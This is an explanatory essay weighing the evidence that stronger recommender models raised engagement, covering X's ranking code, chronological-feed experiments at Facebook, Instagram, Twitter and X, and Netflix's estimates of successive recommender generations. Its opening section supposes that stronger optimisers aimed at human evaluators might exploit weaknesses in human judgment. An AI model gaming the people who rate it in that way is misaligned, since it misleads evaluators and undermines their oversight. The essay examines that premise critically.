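# Have more capable recommender models extracted more engagement?

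## What is being measured when a recommender is said to gain engagement?

A recommender chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, X and TikTok, the home page of Netflix, and the product suggestions on shopping sites. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social media companies adopted them only in the 2010s. The models have grown from simple lists of products that people buy together into large neural networks. Companies regularly report that a new model has raised engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, views, likes or days active.

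People cite those reports in an argument that makes three claims. The first is that more capable recommender models got more engagement from their users. The second is that the models did this by exploiting weaknesses in human judgment, which means finding inputs that draw a response the person would reject on reflection. The third is that the pattern will hold for stronger optimisers aimed at human evaluators. An optimiser is any process that searches for outputs that score high on a chosen measure, and a human evaluator is a person whose approval or rating a developer uses to train or check an AI system.

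A reader could accept some of these three claims and reject others. A better model might raise viewing simply because it finds films that people like, without harming anyone's judgment. And even if a recommender were proven to exploit a weakness in people watching a video feed, people grading an AI system's answers might not share that weakness. But all three claims rely on reported gains in engagement, so it matters how companies arrive at those numbers.

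### From candidates to a ranked list

X has published much of the code behind its For You feed, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version step by step. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters drop posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A model then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 different responses, among them a like, a reply and a repost. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

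score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₁₅P₁₅

Here P₁ is the predicted probability of one response and w₁ is the weight that X gives it. Other rules then adjust the score. For example, the code by default multiplies a reply's score by 0.5625 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. Finally, the software orders the posts and inserts advertisements and account suggestions among them.

The weights determine which kinds of engagement the feed favors. In the documentation from the 2023 release, when the company was still called Twitter, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 1%. Post A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154, and post B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31. Post B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. With equal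 weights, post A would rank higher.

Outsiders rarely know the weights in use. X set all 30 of them to zero in the code that Bekavac and Mayer examined and keeps the real values private, so the code shows which responses X predicts but not how it weights them. Platforms also change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out. In January 2026 X released a newer version of its code, which scores posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind the chatbot Grok. The scoring is meant to increase likes and reduce blocks, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026).

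The generations of recommender differ mainly in how they make the prediction. The oldest, collaborative filtering, uses overlaps in behaviour, such as two products often being bought by the same customers. Its best-known form, matrix factorization, represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers learned from past behaviour and predicts a response from how well the two lists match. Deep networks replaced that simple matching with many layers of computation, which can also use inputs such as the user's location or the text of a post. A sequence model processes a user's history in order to predict the next action, so last night's viewing can count for more than last year's. A reinforcement learning recommender learns to maximise the reward from its own choices, sometimes over many future steps, so its developer can aim for a return visit next week instead of a click now. A generative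 recommender is a large sequence model that produces the recommended items directly, as a language model produces words.

### What counts as engagement

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Such scores are practical for engineers because each item on the screen gets an immediate reaction or none, whereas nobody can trace a subscriber's satisfaction or a year's advertising revenue back to a single post. Much of the remaining appeal comes from advertising. The institute writes elsewhere that companies tune feeds for session length and daily return visits because those figures represent attention they can sell.

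Engagement can be measured in many ways. Time spent is counted in minutes or hours. Views and plays count how often people start something, and the click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item appeared. Days active counts the days on which a person used the service, and retention measures whether people come back. A platform can raise one of these without raising the others. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, which led creators to use lurid thumbnails that attracted clicks but disappointed viewers. The company then switched to expected watch time.

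The size of a reported gain can also depend on which measure is chosen within a single experiment. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an improved recommender, tested at Netflix in 2025, raised viewing hours by 0.37% and plays by 0.62%, so the average play became slightly shorter. Subscribers tried 1.2% more distinct titles, but the number of days on which they watched anything rose by only 0.21%. The measures differed more in a four-week test of *VCG* (2026), a method for recommending videos in a shopping feed. Videos watched at least halfway rose by 50% (95% confidence interval 22% to 78%), while video starts rose by 8%, with an interval that included zero. On the shopping service Taobao, a generative ranker called *UGR* (2026) raised one click-through measure by 0.45% and transaction volume by 3.29%.

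None of these numbers measures whether people are glad they saw the content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. People may also keep watching because they lack self-control. Time spent can rise because a service got better or because it got more compulsive, so a rise can support the claim that better models got more engagement but can't show whether they exploit users.

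### How well the evidence isolates the model

Companies express a gain as a lift, the relative change in a metric between a changed system and the one it replaces. Lifts are usually small. If people spend 60 minutes a day on an app, a 1% lift in that time is 36 seconds. Because a lift is an average, the same 1% could mean that everyone stays 36 seconds longer, or that one person in a hundred stays another hour while everyone else's time stays the same. The difference matters a lot to anyone worried about compulsive use.

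There are four main kinds of evidence for such gains. A/B tests isolate the model's effect best, followed by holdbacks, structural estimates and, far behind, growth in a company's total usage.

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. Random assignment spreads the effects of holidays, hit shows and advertising campaigns evenly over both groups, so a difference larger than chance must come from the change. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day on it. For 5% of traffic, engineers replaced only the component that picks the best of about 70 possible orderings of the next videos. Time in the app rose by 0.351% (confidence interval 0.27% to 0.42%), or about 25 seconds on two hours a day. A measure of retention over the following week rose by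 0.048%.

An A/B test of this kind covers one change over a short period, and several known biases, including novelty, can distort it. Adding up the lifts from hundreds of tests is therefore a poor way to estimate several years of progress. A holdback partly solves this by keeping some users on an old system while everyone else receives all later changes. The Netflix figures above come from a holdback with 8.56 million subscribers. For 60 days from February 2025, the company froze the recommender for a control group, while the comparison group received every improvement as it shipped. The result is the combined effect of all the changes and cannot be divided among them. It also covers only two months of engineering. Measuring a decade of progress this way would have required Netflix to keep some customers on the same recommender for ten years.

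A structural estimate fills that gap with a model of how people choose. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted one to the viewing of about two million Netflix users in the United States over 35 days. On each day a user picks one title or does something else. The value v of a title is the user's taste for it plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and the probability of choosing title j is

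P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(vₖ))

where the sum runs over every title in the catalogue and the 1 stands for not watching. With taste and bonus separated, the researchers could swap in a different set of recommendations and calculate how often people would watch. They estimated that going back to matrix factorization would reduce engagement by 4%. Engagement here means the probability that a user plays anything on a given day, not hours watched.

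It is hard to separate viewers' taste for a title from the effect of recommending it, because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to watch them anyway. The researchers assume that, once they account for everything the recommender knew about the user, the title and the moment, the remaining differences in who was shown what are as good as random. This is plausible because Netflix deliberately varies some recommendations to learn from them. They checked the assumption against an experiment in which eight groups of about a million users each saw more of some categories and less of others. The model's predictions of where viewers would switch had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. That is a good result, but the experiment changed recommendations only about as much as routine tests do. Replacing the entire recommender is a far larger change, and no group of users in 2025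 actually had the older system.

Company totals are the weakest evidence. Netflix members watched about 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and Aridor and colleagues write that the recommender drives roughly 80% of them. The 80% figure goes back to a 2015 paper and describes where viewing came from, so it includes many people who started a film from the home page but would have searched for it, or for another one, if the page had been worse. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that entirely random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%. The two percentages use different measures, and the second compares the recommender with random suggestions rather than with none, but the gap between them is a good reason not to credit the model with every recommended hour. A rise in total hours from one year to the next also reflects new subscribers, new shows and changes to the product.

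All four kinds share a weakness. Companies run the experiments, employ most of the researchers and choose what to publish, and they seldom publish failed tests.

### Why an offline gain need not become an online one

Before a live test, engineers usually calculate an offline metric, which scores a model's predictions on logged data without showing anything to users. Academics depend on this method because few have access to a platform. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls offline evaluation the dominant approach in research, but notes that the field generally regards online evaluation as the most realistic.

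The logs used in offline tests contain reactions only to items people came across, largely through an earlier recommender, and each user has seen a tiny part of the catalogue. A new model gets no credit for finding an excellent film if the user never saw it. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) treats this sparsity and bias as reasons offline tests may rank models incorrectly.

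A model's measured gain also depends on the rest of the pipeline. *PAIR* (2026) describes a new candidate-gathering model at LinkedIn that raised click-through by 7.5% in a live test, less than the offline results had suggested. Its developers had expected this because later ranking, presentation and the user's situation all affect clicks.

A higher score on an offline metric can also go with more of one kind of engagement and less of another. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained a single model for the German retailer OTTO with an adjustable balance between clicks and orders, then tested five settings of that balance for two weeks, each on a different random group of users. Their offline metric, Recall@20, measures how often the item a user clicked next appears in the model's top 20. A 1% increase in Recall@20 went with about 0.9% more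 clicks per item shown and about 0.2% fewer purchases per click. Units sold still rose overall.

Even when offline and online metrics both rise, they are in different units. *OneModel* (2026) reports a 0.3% offline gain in AUC for clicks and a 1.25% online rise in user interactions. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one, and it has no fixed conversion into clicks or minutes.

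Offline metrics can predict online gains. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), which describes rankers for a delivery platform, reports that offline gains from the platform's earlier models had consistently led to online gains. The next model also did better online, raising the rate at which customers tried new merchants by 5.5%. But the platform had already run live tests on its own customers, which showed which offline metric to trust.

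## How much more engagement does a ranked feed get than a chronological one?

Most large social platforms once showed posts from followed accounts newest first, or used some other simple rule, and later moved to ranking by predicted engagement. Instagram and Twitter made the change in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with people from seven platforms. The older kind of feed is easy to bring back, so researchers can give it to some users, leave the rest on the ranked feed and compare the two groups.

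Ranking can increase use by changing which posts people see. A user might follow 400 accounts that together publish 600 posts a day, but have the patience for only 40. A chronological feed shows her the 40 most recent when she opens the app. A ranked feed shows her the 40 with the highest predicted scores, chosen from all 600 and, on services such as X, from strangers' posts as well. She sees fewer dull posts, so she has less reason to stop, and she is much less likely to run out of new ones.

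### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known comparison took place around the 2020 US presidential election. That August, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, recruited US adults through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. Participants agreed to share data on their activity and received five surveys. They could also let software track what they did on other apps and sites. About 40,000 people took part, according to a press report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months and left the others on the default algorithm.

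Participants spent substantially less time on the platforms when their feed was chronological. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the research team's own summary published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants on the default algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the algorithm group (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Cunningham and colleagues report a similar average decline over the three months on Facebook, 20%, and a smaller one on Instagram, 10%. People on the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less.

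Some accounts of the experiment give a much larger effect. The press report says that the chronological group spent around half as much time on the apps, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports a 73% fall. Both seem to misread the comparison with the average user. If the average user spent 30 minutes a day on Facebook, the algorithm group would spend about 52 minutes and the chronological group about 41. The chronological group's excess over the average user would be half the algorithm group's, 11 minutes instead of 22, but its total time would be only about a fifth lower.

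Some of the lost time went to competitors. Over the three-month study, participants on the chronological feed spent 2.19 hours more on TikTok, a rise of 36%, and 5.63 hours more on YouTube, a rise of 20%, according to Iyer. Press accounts place this shift among the Instagram participants. The extra time comes to about a minute and a half a day on TikTok and just under four minutes on YouTube. The TikTok percentage looks large because these people used TikTok little already, about six hours in three months. So part of the time that ranking adds to one app would otherwise go to other apps, and ranking raises a person's total time online by less than it raises their time on Instagram.

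In a sister experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of another group of participants. That group spent 64% more time on Facebook than the average user, while its comparison group spent 73% more, so removing reshares reduced time spent by about 5%. Removing ranking reduced it by roughly four times as much.

Everyone in these experiments had chosen to take part. For the reshares study, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation consented, or 193,880 people. Participants also used Facebook far more than most people, as the 73% figure shows. The researchers weighted their main estimates by days active, number of friends and other traits to make the sample resemble the population. Weights can't correct for unrecorded traits, though, and willingness to be studied may be one. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because heavy users have more time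 to cut but may also have the firmest habits.

Meta's involvement raises a different concern, although the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. The fall in time spent is probably the finding least open to this doubt. Meta's own logs recorded it, and a company wary of criticism over compulsive use would have little reason to exaggerate it.

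### Facebook's earlier test and Twitter's holdback

Facebook had already run a similar test internally. In February 2018, a researcher at the company all but shut off ranking for 0.05% of users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Kantrowitz (2021) described the test from leaked documents in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. Facebook ran it on a slice of its users rather than on survey volunteers, so the sample was not limited to people who agreed to take part.

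With the chronological feed, engagement dropped significantly, people hid 50% more posts, and content from Facebook Groups rose to the top. Facebook also earned more from advertising, which a Birchtree blog post, *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money*, took to mean that users had spent more time on the service. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an archived Facebook document from 2018, apparently about the same test, in which time spent was down 3% after 10 days and still falling when the experiment ended. Ad revenue could have risen anyway if people scrolled past more posts, and so more ads, looking for something they wanted to read. If so, the chronological feed would have looked better measured by posts viewed than by minutes spent.

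Twitter ran a much longer comparison. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left some users on the chronological one, and it still maintained this holdback years later. Users in the holdback had about 38% fewer impressions (appearances of a post on someone's screen) a day than users with the ranked timeline, which means ranked users saw about 61% more posts. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, used the holdback to study abusive posts. A slightly smaller share of what ranked users saw was borderline abusive, but they saw so many more posts that their total exposure was higher.

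The falls of 3% after ten days, 20% over three months and 38% after several years can't be read as a single curve, because they come from two companies and different years, and the last one counts posts while the others count time. Together they still show that the loss doesn't fade. Several platforms told the workshop behind the review that they also keep long-term chronological groups, and that time spent and retention in those groups stayed substantially lower for months or years. If people used a chronological feed less only because they disliked the change, the gap would eventually close as they got used to it.

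### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

The company ran or helped run all the tests described so far. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment done without the platform's help. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked tab, For You, and a chronological one, Following, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them. They could also test both directions at once, switching ranking on for people who had been without it and off for people who had been using it.

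The survey company YouGov recruited participants from its US panel who said they used X at least several times a month. Of these, 6,043 completed a first survey in July 2023, when 76% were on X's default ranked feed and 24% were on the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and offered the equivalent of $2.50 for staying on it and returning for a second survey. Participants spent an average of seven weeks and a day in the study, and 4,965 finished it.

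The measure of engagement was an index built from survey answers about people's use of X. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than those who stayed (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). If the index is roughly bell-shaped, that would move the median person to about the 56th percentile. On one question, 82.1% of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed.

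Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations (confidence interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01), which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap on the same question was 1.6 percentage points, also not statistically significant.

Switching the algorithm on thus seems to have a larger effect than switching it off. The researchers found a sharper asymmetry in political opinions, which became more conservative when people switched ranking on but didn't move back when others switched it off. Their explanation is that the ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users then follow those accounts. They keep seeing posts from those accounts after they return to a chronological feed, which shows only followed accounts.

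To test this, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to ranking followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off made no significant difference to whom they followed. The researchers also compared what the chronological tab would show participants. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common there for people who had switched to ranking for the seven weeks than for people who had never switched. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

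The same mechanism could explain the asymmetry in engagement. When people have used For You for years, ranking has helped build the list of accounts they follow, so their chronological feed is already partly optimised when they switch back to it. The evidence for this is weaker than for politics, however. Entertainment accounts gained more space in the ranked feed than any other kind in the study, but switching ranking on had no detectable effect on the entertainment accounts people followed. If followed accounts were the main reason engagement held up, we would expect a change there.

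The asymmetry in engagement may not be real. The two confidence intervals overlap once one estimate's sign is flipped, and a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations in each direction would be consistent with both results. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, so the estimate for that group is imprecise.

The two groups also differed before the study began. People on the chronological feed had chosen to switch from the default, were slightly older, used X a little more often and were more likely to use it for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't change the main pattern, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that traits they couldn't observe, such as a desire for control, might make people both choose a different feed and react differently to a change.

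Some participants also didn't stay on their assigned feed. About 85% reported using it always or most of the time, and a browser extension that some of them installed showed 89% on the correct feed. People who switch back to their old feed pull the measured effect toward zero, because the analysis still counts them in their assigned group. The estimates were very similar after the researchers corrected for this. The dropout rate was 1.8 percentage points higher among people who had to change feeds, but the researchers' checks suggest that this didn't explain the results.

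A larger limitation is that the 2023 experiment on X didn't measure minutes. An index of self-reported use can't be converted into time, so the 0.14 can't be compared with the 20% fall on Facebook to tell which platform's ranking has the larger effect. It is also unclear whether the effect would be the same today, because the experiment tested an older system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that in October 2026 Musk, X's owner, outlined models meant to predict more accurately how long people will spend viewing a post.

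### What the contrast measures

These experiments compare two whole products, which differ in more than the model that orders the posts. On X, for example, only the ranked tab brings in posts from strangers. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that hundreds of participants would see on each tab. The median post had 933 likes on the ranked tab and 40 on the chronological tab. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common on the ranked tab, and posts from entertainment accounts were about 21% more common. An experiment that swaps the tabs can't show how much of the extra engagement comes from better ordering and how much from having all of X to draw on. Showing everyone the day's most popular posts might capture some of the gain without predicting anything about individual users.

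These tests also don't compare a purely chronological feed with one ranked only by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological groups usually keep some quality filters and variety rules, while the ranked groups get the full production system, which includes many terms besides predicted engagement. Some of those terms demote material the company considers low-quality. When Meta's participants moved to the chronological feed in 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by about 69%.

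The quality terms probably account for little of the difference in use, at least over a few months. Facebook once removed many of them for a random group of users and kept the rest of the ranking. After one month, the group had about 0.4% more impressions, a far smaller change than removing ranking causes. But after two years, the same users were less active than the comparison group. Demoting clickbait seems to reduce use slightly at first and increase it later.

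The tests are further limited because they change one person's feed at a time. A user with a chronological feed still sees posts by people whose own feeds are ranked and who write with ranking in mind. The tests also don't measure how losing readers affects the people who post. If a whole platform went chronological, frequent posters would gain an advantage and people would adapt how they post, so engagement could be higher or lower than the experiments imply.

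*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated retweeting to estimate the effect of switching every user to a chronological feed. Retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average, but they rose in about a third of the simulated months. The simulated users could see only accounts they had already retweeted, so the chronological feed spread their attention more evenly over those accounts instead of concentrating it on the ones that similar users favoured. The result depends on that simplification and on retweets as the measure, so it is weak evidence about time spent. It does show that whether a chronological feed raises or lowers engagement could depend on what people are posting that month.

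By 2020, people on Facebook and Instagram had used ranked feeds for years, and had formed their lists of friends and pages and their habits of checking the app under ranking. A chronological feed built on those lists may keep people longer than one built from scratch would, in which case the experiments understate what ranking has added over time. They may also overstate it, because someone who had always used a chronological feed might have learned to follow fewer accounts and choose them more carefully, and would then get more out of it than someone switched to it for three months. None of the experiments followed new users who had never seen a ranked feed, so they can't show which effect is larger.

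Lower use also doesn't necessarily mean a worse experience. In an experiment on the social network Bluesky, people on a reverse-chronological feed reported a positive experience and saw contentious content less often than under engagement-based ranking, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

These studies all compare a platform without predictive ranking to the same platform with the ranking it used at the time. They are good evidence that optimising a feed for engagement increases engagement, and on Facebook the difference was about a fifth of users' time. They don't compare weaker rankers with stronger ones, so they don't directly test whether more capable recommenders get more engagement.

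A 20% gap between chronological and ranked feeds could have built up in very different ways. The first simple ranking model might have produced nearly all of it, with years of later work adding a fraction of a percent at a time. Or each new generation of models might have added about as much as the last, with more gains still to come.

Twitter's holdback could in principle have distinguished between these. Twitter kept the held-back users on the same simple feed while it improved the ranked timeline, so a gap in engagement that widened from year to year would have suggested that better models were adding engagement, although changes in the rest of the service could also have widened it. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one figure for the gap, from a single point in time, so it doesn't show a trend. To see what each generation added, researchers have to compare one recommender with another.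 Netflix has published the most on this, and Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that matrix factorization already achieved most of its recommender's advantage over random suggestions.

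## How much did successive generations of recommender add at Netflix?

Netflix has changed its recommender many times over the past twenty years, and its researchers have estimated the effects of some of the changes. One study compares the 2025 system with matrix factorization, the kind of method Netflix relied on about ten years earlier. Another measures the gain from two months of further engineering. The two studies imply very different rates of progress.

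### Matrix factorization and the Netflix Prize

Matrix factorization starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Almost all of the table is empty, because nobody rates more than a small part of the catalogue. To fill the gaps, the method gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, called factors. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write the predicted rating as

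r̂ = μ + b(film) + b(user) + (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ)

Here μ is the average rating over all films, b(film) is how far this film usually scores above or below that average, and b(user) is how generous or harsh this user usually is. The p's are the user's factors and the q's are the film's. In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more, and a critical viewer, Joe, tends to give 0.3 less. The model therefore estimates that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars, before accounting for his taste.

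The factors account for Joe's taste. Suppose there are only two, which happen to correspond to romance and spectacle. *Titanic* has 0.9 on romance and 0.8 on spectacle, while Joe has −0.6 and 0.3, since he dislikes romance and mildly enjoys spectacle. Multiplying the two numbers for each factor gives −0.54 and 0.24, which add up to −0.30, so the prediction falls to 3.6 stars.

Nobody labels the factors, and a real system has perhaps 20 to 100 of them. The computer learns them by predicting ratings it already has and correcting its errors. If Joe gave *Titanic* 4 stars, the prediction was 0.4 too low. With a step size of 0.1, his romance factor moves up by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036 and his spectacle factor by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.032. The film's factors move by the same rule, and the computer repeats this many times over all the ratings. A penalty on large factors keeps the system from fitting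 a user's few ratings too closely.

The method became famous through the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026). In practice the prize rewarded accuracy in predicting star ratings. Contestants received 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,000 users, and Netflix scored their predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Netflix's own system scored 0.9514, according to Leskovec's *Mining Massive Datasets* (2015), so a 10% improvement required an error of about 0.856. The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in September 2009 with an improvement of 10.06%, according to *The Netflix Prize and Singular Value Decomposition*.

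The prize is weak evidence about engagement. The winning entry combined a large number of models, and Netflix adopted variants of only some of them because the extra accuracy of the full collection wasn't worth the effort (Murray, 2016, lecture notes). Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that star ratings mattered when Netflix posted DVDs, partly because a rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the disc. Once people streamed, Netflix could see what they played and when they stopped watching, and it found better ways to help them choose than relying on high predicted ratings.

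### What Netflix would lose by going back

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated what later systems added using their model of daily viewing choices, which adds a bonus to a user's taste for a title if Netflix recommends it. The model calculates taste much as matrix factorization does, by multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a list for the title, but a small sequence model recalculates the user's list as their viewing history grows. The bonus varies by title and by place on the homepage. The model has separate bonuses for the billboard, which is the most prominent place and shows a single title across the width of the screen, for the first five titles in each of the first five rows, and for the first ten titles in each of the first ten rows.

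An invented example with two films shows how a better recommender raises engagement in this model. A user's taste values are −3 for film A and −4 for film B, and not watching has a value of 0. With no recommendation, the chance that she watches anything is (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or 6.4%. With a bonus of 1.1, recommending film B raises that chance to 9.5%, and recommending film A raises it to 14.4%. The same bonus adds more viewing when it goes to the film she already prefers.

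The researchers then swapped in three simpler recommenders and kept everything else the same, including the number of recommendations each user sees. One picks titles at random, one shows everybody the most popular titles, and one uses matrix factorization. In the table, engagement is the probability that a user plays anything on a given day, scaled so that the 2025 system is at 100. The table also shows the change in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of viewing. The index is 0.1 if ten titles share viewing equally and 0.5 if two do.

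| Recommender | Engagement (2025 system = 100) | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | 88 | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | 96 | +37.5% |
| 2025 system | 100 | none |

On these estimates, moving from popular titles to matrix factorization, the first step into personalisation, raises engagement by about 9% (96/88). The decade of work that followed, up to the 2025 system, adds about 4% (100/96), roughly half as much.

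The 4% depends on how good the matrix factorization is, and Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version that they say doesn't represent any system Netflix ran. The 2015 recommender described by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt combined algorithms that mixed personal signals with popularity, picked up trends lasting from minutes to days, and had just begun to choose the rows on each homepage individually. It also seems to have spread viewing more widely. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated an "effective catalog size", which is close to 1 if everyone watches the same video and close to the size of the full catalogue if viewing is even. At a typical depth in the list, it was about four times as large for personalised rankings as for a popularity ranking. In the table, matrix factorization is nearly as concentrated as popularity. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap suggests that the simulated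 system is weaker than Netflix's 2015 system. If so, the decade's real gain was smaller than 4%.

Zielnicki and colleagues give a reason why it could be larger. Their bonus reflects viewers' trust in today's recommendations, and viewers would probably trust a worse system less. The researchers therefore describe their estimates as likely lower bounds. Trust would presumably fall most under the worst recommenders, so this correction would also widen the gaps at the bottom of the table, and wouldn't make the last decade look more productive than the step before it.

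The recent gain can look larger in total dollars than it does per member. Internal Netflix estimates imply that reverting to matrix factorization now would cost about as much as reverting from matrix factorization to popularity would have cost in 2015, which Aridor and colleagues put at more than $1 billion. But Netflix had about 65 million members in 2015 and has more than 300 million now, so the loss per member would be much smaller.

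### How far to trust the simulation

If the recommender used information about users that the researchers' model lacked, the model would count some viewing that would have happened anyway as an effect of recommendations, and the estimated losses would be too large. The researchers re-estimated the model on some of the data from their randomised experiment with eight groups of users, where this problem shouldn't arise, and found similar bonuses.

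When Netflix made some titles less visible in that experiment, some viewers moved to other titles and some watched nothing. The share of the lost viewing that goes to each alternative is called a diversion ratio, and the model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results. For example, if the less visible titles lose 2 percentage points of viewing probability and the probability of watching nothing rises by 0.5 points, the diversion ratio to watching nothing is 25%.

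The diversion ratio to not watching matters most for engagement, because engagement falls only when somebody plays nothing. The experiment measured this ratio just eight times, once per group, and the good overall fit also includes many ratios for single titles. The model could therefore describe how viewers move between shows well and still be somewhat wrong about how many would turn Netflix off.

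### Whether recommendations produce 80% of viewing

Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated why users are more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch the same title without a recommendation. Selection, the fact that Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them, accounts for 51.3% of the gap. Exposure, the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user, accounts for 6.8%. Targeting, the extra response to a recommendation among the users Netflix picked compared with an average user, accounts for the remaining 41.9%.

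Suppose an average user has a 0.1% chance of watching a documentary on a given day without a recommendation, and a user to whom Netflix recommends it has a 3.1% chance. Selection makes up 1.54 points of the 3-point gap, exposure 0.20 and targeting 1.26. Without the recommendation, the second user would still have a 1.64% chance. Whatever the real probabilities are, a 51.3% share for selection means that the users Netflix picks would be at least half as likely to watch the title without the recommendation.

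Under matrix factorization the three parts are roughly equal. The researchers conclude that the newer system's advantage comes from finding the right viewers rather than from showing people titles. Moderately popular titles gain the most from this, because most people will watch a hit anyway and a very obscure title may have too few potential viewers for the system to find.

The most quoted statistic about Netflix is that recommendations produce 80% of what people watch. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the remaining 20% came from search. The 80% therefore includes every hour that didn't start with a search. Their list of recommendation algorithms includes the one that orders the Continue Watching row, so an hour spent on the sixth episode of a series that a friend suggested could count as influenced by the recommender.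 Zielnicki and colleagues don't treat that row as a recommendation.

The claim has become stronger as people repeated it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote only that the recommender influences choice, whereas Aridor and colleagues write that it drives viewing. *Free Will in an Algorithmic World*, an article excerpted on a Towson University web page, uses the figure as evidence that people have less freedom of choice than they believe. But a viewer has lost no freedom if the film she finds on the homepage is one she already wanted to watch.

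Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), also at Netflix, warn against this kind of inference in *Beyond Raw Engagement* because raw counts of views and clicks combine the effects of a title's quality, the model's behavior, the title's position on the screen and the number of people it could reach. They instead estimate a title's contribution as the engagement Netflix would lose if the title disappeared and the recommender put its next-best choice in the same place. They checked a version of this method against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed whole rows from the homepage. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the engagement actually lost.

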